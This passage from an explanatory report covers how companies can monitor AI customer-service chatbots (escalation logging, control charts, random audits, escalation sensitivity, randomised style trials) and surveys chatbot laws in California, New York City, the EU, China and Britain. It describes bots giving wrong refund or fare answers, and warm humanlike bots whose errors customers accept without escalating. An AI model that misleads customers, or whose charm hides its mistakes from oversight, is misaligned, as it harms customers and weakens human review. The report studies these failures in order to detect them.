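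Schmitz and colleagues searched in 12 countries and found 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Ten involved complaints to regulators or similar reports. The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, and requests became longer or more complex in 90%. The researchers say that their method can't establish cause, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT. They also counted only cases already attributed to AI, so the collection can't show how common these surges are.

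A complaint form with separate boxes for the order number, the amount and what the bot said may make complaints easier to compare, whether a person or an AI wrote them. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined 12,451 complaints in US federal courts, where a complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit, and found a smaller gap between AI-written and earlier complaints when they used a standard form. Without a standard form, legal citations were 51% denser in complaints flagged as AI-written than in complaints from before AI. On standard forms, they were about 13% less dense.

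All this makes it risky to judge a bot by comparing complaints before and after a change. Suppose a warmer bot makes customers 20% less likely to complain, while AI writing tools make complaints 25% more common. A company with 100 complaints a month would still have 100 (100 × 0.8 × 1.25), and might conclude that the new style had made no difference.

A company could also respond to the extra complaints by making it harder to complain. Governments added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues warn that these mostly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. In New Zealand, poor patients were already among the least likely to complain, so such obstacles could remove some of the few reports a company gets from poor customers.

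### Log every route to a person

Monitoring starts with recording every attempt to reach a person, including failed ones. In an invented example, 60 out of 1,000 customers ask for a person. Of these, 35 get one, 15 give up when the bot asks for more details and 10 are told that nobody is available. The bot, the monitoring programs and supervisors transfer another 85 chats to a person. The escalation rate is 12% (35 + 85 = 120 chats), which leaves out the 25 customers who asked for a person and didn't get one.

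If the bot starts asking an extra question before each transfer and another 15 customers give up, the escalation rate drops to 10.5%, even though just as many customers are asking for a person. A company that logs only completed transfers would think the bot had improved. If it also logged requests, it would see that the transfer process had become worse.

Each record should include:

- who or what started the escalation, and why
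- how many replies the bot had sent by then
- whether the customer reached a person, and after how long
- the version of the bot, including its style and what it said about human staff
- any repeat contact or formal complaint in the following weeks, by any channel.

The number of bot replies before a handover matters because frustration alerts can come late, as they did at Alibaba. If the escalation rate stays at 12% but the typical handover comes after the bot's seventh reply instead of its third, customers are waiting longer for help.

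The employee who takes over could also record, with one click, whether the bot had made an error. Employees may leave a lot unreported, as doctors do, so someone should also check a sample of these records.

### Put limits on both sides of the rate

Escalation rates vary from day to day even when nothing has changed. A control chart helps to separate ordinary variation from something that needs investigating. It plots the rate over time between an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard errors from the normal level. (A standard error, also called sigma, measures how much a rate typically varies by chance.)

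For a rate p and n chats a day, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With a normal escalation rate of 12% and 10,000 chats a day, this gives:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.00325, or 0.325 percentage points

Three standard errors are about one percentage point, so the limits are close to 11% and 13%, or roughly 1,100 and 1,300 escalations a day. If nothing changes, the rate should fall outside these limits by chance about once a year.

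The company should set an alert for when the escalation rate falls below 11%, as well as for when it rises above 13%. Extra escalations cost money, but a drop may mean that the button for reaching a person has broken or that somebody has edited the bot's instructions to make it friendlier. The drop may also have a harmless explanation, such as the end of a sale that had produced many complicated questions. If nobody can find one, the company should audit extra chats from those days.

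The formula assumes that chats are independent of one another, but a postal strike can send hundreds of people to the bot with the same problem, and escalation rates may differ between Mondays and Sundays. A company should check the limits against its own past data. If they produce too many false alarms, it should widen them or set a separate baseline for each day of the week.

Three-sigma limits are also slow to catch small changes. If the true rate falls from 12% to 11.5%, each day has only about a 7% chance of being below the lower limit, so the first alert would take about two weeks on average. A second rule can help, such as starting a review when the rate is below 12% for eight days in a row. After the drop to 11.5%, the next eight days would have about a 62% chance of all being below 12%.

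Formal complaints are usually too rare for a daily chart. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* counted 1,816 complaints in 1,680,828 primary-care visits in 2021, or 108 per 100,000. At that rate, a bot with 10,000 chats a day would get about 11 complaints daily, with alert limits at roughly 1 and 21, so complaints could halve without setting off an alert. Over a 30-day month, it would get about 324 complaints, with limits at about 270 and 378, so the same fall would set off an alert.

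### Audit the chats that nobody escalated

To find out how many errors the bot makes, which neither chart shows, employees have to check a random sample of chats, including those that ended without escalation. The sample has to be random because customers who leave low ratings or return with the same problem aren't typical, and a customer who believes a wrong answer may do neither.

Auditors also need the account records, as the Taobao refund case showed. An auditor could use the order and the policy to work out what the customer should have received before reading the bot's reply, so that a confident or charming reply is less likely to influence the audit.

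The number of chats to audit depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% margin of error of m, the formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

If the company expects an error rate of about 5% and wants to know it to within one percentage point, it needs to check about 1,825 chats (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). For a margin of two points, it needs about 460. The total number of chats hardly matters unless the sample is a large share of it, so a bot with a million chats a month needs about the same sample size as one with 100,000.

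A company can also audit more of the chats where errors are likely or costly, as long as it then weights each type of chat by its share of the total. Suppose refunds make up 10% of chats and the bot gets 14% of them wrong, compared with 4% of everything else. If auditors check equal numbers of each, they will find errors in 9% of their sample, but the true rate is 5% (0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4%). In the New York malpractice study, weighting roughly halved the claim rate, from 2.9% (eight claims from 280 patients) to 1.5%.

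Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they check 10,000 chats, 500 of which contain an error, and they miss a fifth of the errors and wrongly flag 1% of the good chats. They will report 400 real errors and 95 false ones. Their total of 495 is close to the true 500, even though they missed 100 errors. A second auditor should recheck some of the chats, including those that the first auditor passed.

When an audit finds that a customer was underpaid, the company should pay the difference. This is fair, and it means the audit helps those customers as well as producing a statistic.

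### Calculate escalation sensitivity

The company can estimate escalation sensitivity by auditing both escalated and unescalated chats. The example below covers a 30-day month with 300,000 chats, of which 12% escalate.

| Type of chat | Chats in the month | Chats audited | Errors found | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not escalated | 264,000 | 1,825 | 73 | 10,560 |
| Escalated because of the error | Part of the 36,000 escalated | Part of the 1,000 audited | 200 | 7,200 |
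| Escalated for another reason | Part of the 36,000 escalated | Part of the 1,000 audited | 30 | 1,080 |

The bot made about 18,840 errors, and 7,200 of them led to escalation, so the sensitivity is about 38%. The 1,080 errors in the last row don't count as successes. For example, a bot might quote the wrong fee in a chat that goes to an employee only because all large refunds need approval, and the employee may never notice the mistake.

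This estimate is imprecise. The sample of unescalated chats puts their error rate between 3.1% and 4.9%, and that uncertainty alone gives a sensitivity between 34% and 44%. A rise from 38% one month to 41% the next would therefore not be good evidence of improvement.

To count silent errors, the company also has to exclude cases in which the customer complained without escalating. If three of the 73 customers did so, the estimate falls from 10,560 to about 10,100. Some complaints arrive weeks later, so each month's estimate will keep changing for a while.

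### Randomise the style

Charts and audits can show that escalations or errors have changed, but only the randomised trial described earlier, which compares plain and humanlike versions of the same bot, can show whether style was the reason. Outside changes, such as better AI tools for writing complaints, would affect both groups equally. The company should randomise by customer rather than by chat, so that returning customers get the same version and their repeat contacts are counted in the right group.

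The escalation half of the test takes little labor because software can count every transfer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escalation rate from 12% to 11%, the company needs about 16,000 chats with each bot, which takes just over three days at 10,000 chats a day across both bots.

Counting errors is much more expensive. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

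n in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The company needs about 8,150 audited chats in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 6%. Spreading them over several weeks would cover weekends, holidays and returning customers.

The example below shows why the company needs both halves. Auditors check 8,150 random chats with each bot, whether or not they escalated.

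| | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with an error | 408 | 489 |
| Errors that led to escalation | 163 | 147 |
| Errors that did not | 245 | 342 |
| Escalation sensitivity | 40% | 30% |

Escalations caused by errors fall by only 16, or 0.2% of chats. If other escalations stay the same, this drop is far too small to distinguish from chance variation in the escalation rate. Yet errors that nobody escalates rise by 40%. The drop in sensitivity from 40% to 30% would be statistically significant in a test of this size, so the same audits can show both that the bot makes more errors and that a smaller share of them reaches a person.

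The effect of a humanlike style on escalation rates may change as people get used to the bot. A company could keep 5% of customers on the plain version permanently. At 10,000 chats a day, that gives 15,000 plain chats a month for comparison, enough to notice if a harmless style becomes harmful after a software update.

### Break the results down

An overall sensitivity figure can hide a group of customers for whom the bot's errors are rarely escalated. Suppose 90% of chats are in English and 10% are in Polish, and the bot makes errors equally often in both. If 40% of errors in English and 10% of errors in Polish are escalated, overall sensitivity is 37%. That is close to the English figure, even though 90% of errors in Polish are not escalated. The frustration monitor might work badly in Polish, or the button for reaching a person might exist only in English.

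The company should therefore report escalations, errors and sensitivity separately by issue, language and customer group. The medical evidence gives good reason to look at age and income in particular. The acceptable level of sensitivity also depends on how serious the error is. A company might tolerate low sensitivity for delivery dates that are a day out, but not for wrong advice about a missed loan payment.

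Small groups need longer monitoring periods. With 200 chats a day and a normal escalation rate of 12%, the three-sigma limits are about 5% and 19%, so the rate could fall by half without triggering an alert. Combining a week's chats narrows the limits to about 9% and 15%.

More groups also mean more false alarms. If a company compares its bots in 20 groups and uses the usual 5% threshold, it should expect about one significant difference even when style has no effect. It can name in advance the few groups it cares most about and treat a significant difference in any other group as a reason to collect more data.

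Some of this analysis doesn't require asking customers about their income or education. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used postal codes to compare 687,241 US consumer-finance complaints by the area's education level and how urban it was. The method is crude, since a poor customer can live in a rich area, but it could reveal that the bot's errors go unnoticed more often in some places.

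### What automated checks can do

Software can read every chat, which is impractical for a team of auditors. *SCOPE* pairs the test for a genuine transfer described earlier with a check on whether escalation was warranted. A language model determines whether the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times and whether the bot's final reply connects the customer with a person. Ordinary code then passes the chat if both are true or both are false.

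The test set contained 286 customer-service conversations that people had labelled:

| | Bot escalated | Bot did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation warranted | 74 (correct) | 69 (missed) |
| Escalation not warranted | 70 (needless) | 73 (correct) |

The program, which splits the policy into simple questions, judged between 82% and 95% of these conversations correctly, depending on which of three small language models answered the questions. When the same models received the whole policy in a single prompt, they judged only 56% to 69% correctly. Running the program on an inexpensive model also cost about one forty-sixth as much as giving the whole task to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rival method that also generates programs was more accurate with two of the three small models.

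The same accuracy could produce mostly false alarms in a live service. About half the test conversations were mishandled, whereas a real company might mishandle 2%. Suppose the check is right 95% of the time about both good and bad handling. Out of 10,000 chats, it would correctly flag 190 of the 200 mishandled ones but also flag 490 good ones, so only 28% of its flags would be correct. At 82% accuracy, under 9% would be correct.

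The company can still use the flags to estimate the total if it knows how often the check is wrong. In the first case, the check flags 6.8% of chats. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 95% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate gives the true figure of 2%. This works only if the check is as accurate on the company's own chats as it was in the test, so employees would have to label some of those chats to find out.

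Whether escalation was "warranted" also depends on the rule. In one example from the paper, a customer wants a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived. The tracking page then shows that somebody signed for it. The customer asks the household, finds that nobody has it and asks for the refund again. The bot promises a review within three to five business days. An early version of the program counted three requests and marked the case as one where the bot should have escalated. The official answer was that it shouldn't have, because the customer's message about the signature contained news that changed the situation and so didn't count as a repeat. That left only two requests, though the customer might well have preferred escalation.

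A bigger problem for safety is that the rule only detects repeated questions, so it misses wrong answers that customers believe. Moffatt accepted the Air Canada bot's answer and bought a ticket, so the rule would not have flagged the conversation. It can measure how well a bot responds to persistent customers, but an audit against account records is still needed.

Some of that audit can be automatic too. Where the correct refund follows from a fixed rule, software can calculate it for every chat and compare it with what the bot promised. Auditors could then spend more time on questions that need judgement, such as whether a customer deserved an exception.

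### Targets, privacy and cost

An escalation rate is a less reliable signal once somebody's bonus depends on it. A manager with a target for fewer escalations can hide the button for reaching a person, shorten the hours when staff are available, or give out a phone number and count the chat as handled by the bot. A target for high escalation sensitivity can be met with a useless bot that sends every customer to a person, since its sensitivity is 100%. The company should report sensitivity beside the share of escalations that were unnecessary, and the people who choose and audit the chats shouldn't work for the manager whose results they affect.

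Pay can make escalation rates a weaker safety signal, even when no one is trying to cheat. When Wang and colleagues studied Alibaba, workers earned the same for a chat assigned to the bot whether the bot or a person finished it. A supervisor who suspected an error therefore had to do extra work for no extra money. If supervisors escalate less often under such a scheme, the bot hasn't necessarily improved.

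Audits also let more employees see customers' private information. A chat and its account record can contain an address, a payment history and the reason someone needed a bereavement fare. The company can reduce the intrusion by removing names, showing auditors only the records relevant to the question, and deleting the copies once it has recorded the result. Some details have to stay, because an auditor needs to know what the customer paid to judge whether the refund was right. Any legal duty to keep complaint records would also limit what the company can delete.

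A large company can afford these audits, though the cost isn't trivial. If each audit takes six minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, 1,825 audits take about 183 hours and cost roughly $5,500. A full comparison of two styles, with 16,300 audits, would cost about $49,000. A small shop can't do this, but it could check 50 refund chats a month. If 5% of chats contain an error, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough to discover a recurring fault.

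Extra escalations also cost money and lengthen the queue for customers who really need help. Suppose a company makes its bot more cautious, and the escalation rate rises from 12% to 17%. At 10,000 chats a day, employees receive 500 more. If 50 of these contain an error and each chat takes eight minutes, the company spends 80 minutes of staff time per additional error caught. Finding an error by auditing unescalated chats would take about 150 minutes, at six minutes a chat and an error rate of 4%. Escalation also reaches the customer while the mistake can still be fixed.

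## What do laws require about access to a person and complaint records?

The safeguards described so far, such as an easy way to reach a person and random audits of finished chats, are mostly voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to require some of them. The rules mainly help customers who ask for a person or complain, and few require a company to look for errors that nobody has reported.

| Rule | Must a person be reachable? | Must the bot be identified as a bot? | Must anyone record escalations or errors? |
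|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609, from January 2027 | Large businesses must make a good-faith effort when asked | Yes, if people are likely to be misled | No |
| New York City's proposal | A one-step route to a person, or certain alternatives | Yes, at the start | Yearly counts of chats without a transfer and of returning customers |
| EU law, ordinary service bots | No general right | Yes, unless it is obvious | No general duty |
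| China's rules of 2021 to 2023 | No general right | Yes, if people may be confused | Generative AI providers must handle complaints |
| UK financial complaint rules | No right to a person on request | Not covered | Every complaint |

### California's right to ask

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide, and protects customers whose account address is in California. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes a right to speak to a human agent from 1 January 2027, which slightly overstates what the law guarantees.

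The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), says that customers must have a simple way to ask for a person during regular business hours, on every platform where the business offers customer service. Letting them type or say "agent" would probably be enough. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
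- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect.

Once a person has answered, the business must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

A business makes a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person one morning and 12 wait 25 minutes because two employees are ill. The business has probably complied if its usual staffing is reasonable. It would have a much weaker defence if most customers waited that long every day because it employed too few people.

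The law also bans large businesses from presenting a service bot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, the business must clearly disclose that the bot is artificial. The duty therefore depends partly on style, since a chatty bot called Teddy is more likely to need a notice than one called "Automated Help". It applies whether or not the business intends to deceive anyone. California's earlier law against disguised bots applied only when somebody meant to deceive people, for instance to sell them something, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) explains.

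A bot can still have a name, make jokes and express sympathy if the business adds the notice. In the truck-driver experiment, humanlike speech kept more people on the line even after the bot had identified itself, so disclosure may not cancel the effects of style.

The exemptions include hospitals' communications about health care and billing, credit-reporting agencies, lines used only for business customers, and phone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. The law also appears to exclude free apps that sell upgrades, though its wording is unclear about whether their paying customers are protected. The law excuses businesses that can't comply because of an outage or emergency.

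Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who never reaches a person can't use it to sue. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. It is unclear from the text whether each late connection is a separate violation. If so, 500 late connections could cost a business up to $4,995,000, compared with a maximum of $5,000 if a prosecutor treated them all as one first violation.

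### What the two sides wanted

Business groups objected mainly to the time limits. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a coalition that included banking, insurance and technology associations argued that the limits would push employees to put speed ahead of care. The coalition also warned that companies would find it harder to deal with urgent calls first, might have to staff for their busiest hours at all times, and would pass the cost on to consumers.

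Rushed work is a real risk because an employee who has to answer quickly may not have time to check the bot's earlier replies, but the option of an appointment should help with sudden peaks. The coalition wanted the duty to apply only when the bot was "unable to address the customer's concerns". That would have been worse for oversight, because a bot that has given a confident wrong answer may seem to have addressed those concerns. The enacted law doesn't include this condition, so customers can ask for a person straight away.

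A union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored the bill. It argued that bots leave people in repetitive loops with scripted responses, and that failing to reach a service can put someone's health or job at risk. The union also had its own interest in the bill, because it wanted to protect customer-service workers from being replaced. The Assembly committee's analysis cites an Ipsos survey in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. These figures reflect stated preferences and opinions, and don't compare humanlike bots with plain ones.

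Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur met many of the objections to his bill by amending it. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an early version that gave businesses five minutes to provide a person and capped total hold times at ten. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) raised those limits to 15 minutes and an hour, and required a good-faith effort instead of a guaranteed result. The amendments also dropped a requirement for online businesses to offer phone support. The Assembly committee said the good-faith wording significantly reduced the burden of compliance.

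Business groups didn't get everything they asked for. They wanted fines of $2,500 and then $5,000, after a chance to fix the problem, but the final maximums are twice as high and there is no such chance. CalChamber had also asked whether businesses could comply by connecting customers to any employee within 15 minutes, or only to one able to resolve the issue. The final text requires a "customer service agent" but doesn't require that agent to have the authority to correct a bill or pay a refund.

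The official summary of an early draft described a process for complaints from customers who couldn't get help from a person. The enacted law leaves that process out, and this cut matters more for oversight than the extra ten minutes. The law also doesn't require businesses to log requests for a person, waiting times or bot errors. A careful company might keep such logs to prove its good faith, but nobody outside the company will routinely see whether requests for a person fell after it gave its bot a warmer manner.

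### New York City would make companies count

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that the city called it the first of its kind in the country, although Newsom had signed California's law three weeks earlier. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on the number of comments, and that companies would then get a transition period.

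New York City's proposed rules would cover any company doing business there whose customer-service system uses technology for all or "substantially all" of its communication. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that this includes phone menus as well as AI chatbots, and that companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human. Unlike in California, a company couldn't avoid the notice by arguing that its bot is too obviously a machine to mislead anyone.

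*Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect people to a human quickly if a bot can't meet their request. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a company could comply by offering a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in line for a person and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long, it could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address or a callback. A company with no route to a person would be presumed to break the rule unless it could show otherwise.

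Under the proposal, it would also be deceptive to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong information. This could help someone who keeps getting bad answers, but a single believable mistake about a refund might not count as a violation. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that.

At least once a year, companies would have to count the automated interactions resolved without a transfer to a person and the interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count helps check the first, because a customer who comes back the next day may not have had the problem solved. But it would also include customers with a new question and miss those who wait four days or go to a shop instead.

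Complaints and human reviews could both fall when a bot's errors become harder to notice. In a hypothetical example, a plain bot and a warm bot each handle 10,000 chats and get 500 wrong.

| What customers do after an error | Plain bot | Warm bot |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a person and get one | 200 | 50 |
| Leave, then return within 72 hours | 150 | 100 |
| Leave and don't return | 150 | 350 |

With the warm bot, 200 more people leave with a wrong answer and don't come back. The bot still looks better on both measures because it has 150 fewer transfers and 50 fewer returning customers. If the company counts every chat without a transfer as resolved, as some vendors nearly do, its yearly figures would not show the additional wrong answers.

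The proposed logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the logs wouldn't show whether the person then corrected the charge or called back as promised.

### The European Union and China

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required most bots that talk to people to identify themselves as AI. The provider, typically the company that develops the bot, must design it to meet this requirement. The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. A service bot that passes as human in conversation is unlikely to qualify for that exception, while a plainly labelled one may already comply with the Act.

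The Act's stronger duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers have to build in human oversight, keep logs, monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance or determine eligibility for certain public benefits. A bot that only tracks parcels or handles shop refunds would normally be exempt from these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed systems to as late as December 2027.

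Data-protection law gives customers a narrower right to reach a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These rules could well cover a bot that rejects a loan application, but probably not one that misstates a returns deadline, because giving information isn't making a decision. The Taobao customer's missing 55 would be a decision of sorts, but it would be hard to argue that its effect was significant enough.

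Financial services have a broader rule. Under an EU directive that countries had to apply from June 2026, consumers who buy many kinds of financial service online can ask for a person if the seller uses tools such as chatbots. They can do this before they sign the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The right exists so that somebody can explain the product, and it doesn't require the seller to record the bot's mistakes.

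China has had parts of these protections for several years. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, lets people refuse fully automated decisions that have a major effect on them. Rules from January 2023 require a clear label on dialogue services that imitate a person and might confuse the public. The generative AI rules of August 2023 require providers to set up a convenient complaints channel and publish how long they take to respond. None of the three would clearly have required the smart-lock maker in the earlier case to put a person on its hotline for a family locked out of their home.

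### Complaint records in British finance

Banks, insurers and other firms regulated by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must record each complaint and what they did about it. They must keep most of these records for at least three years, and records of some investment complaints for at least five. They must also report complaint figures to the FCA, usually twice a year, and look for the root causes of complaints.

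Complaint records give an overseer much more information than a count of transfers. If 40 people complain that a bank's bot quoted the wrong overdraft fee, the bank should have 40 records and someone responsible for investigating the pattern. The FCA's broad definition of a complaint can also cover dissatisfaction typed into a chat window.

The weak point in complaint records is that a bot may not recognise a complaint. A customer who writes "that fee can't be right, I've lost £30" has arguably complained, but a bot might treat the message as a question about fees, apologise and close the chat without recording a complaint. To find out how often this happens, a bank has to read a sample of chats that its software did not classify as complaints.

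A warm bot could also reduce the number of recorded complaints without breaking any rule, if customers accept its apology and never express dissatisfaction.

### Customers who don't know that anything is wrong

A right to a person on request does very little for a customer who hasn't noticed an error. Suppose a bot makes 1,000 errors and customers notice 600 of them. They ask for a person in 300 of those cases, but only 200 requests succeed because the others run into a queue or a dead end. Escalation sensitivity is therefore 20%. A law that made every request succeed would raise it to 30%. Even if the law also persuaded everyone who noticed an error to ask, sensitivity would reach only 60%, because the other 400 customers would see no reason to ask.

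Jake Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee on the day the bot gave the wrong answer but had no reason to question that answer, so California's 15-minute provision would have made no difference.

Disclosure might help a little more, since some people may double-check an answer once they know it came from a machine. But they still couldn't tell from the disclosure which answers are wrong, and none of the disclosure experiments described earlier measured how many errors people caught.

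To protect these customers, the law has to put the duty on the company. British financial regulation comes closest. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get, whether or not anyone complains. Under FCA guidance, firms that find a recurring problem should also consider customers who may have lost out but haven't complained. If one person disputes an overdraft fee and the bank finds that its bot misquoted the fee to 500 people, the bank should consider putting things right for the other 499.
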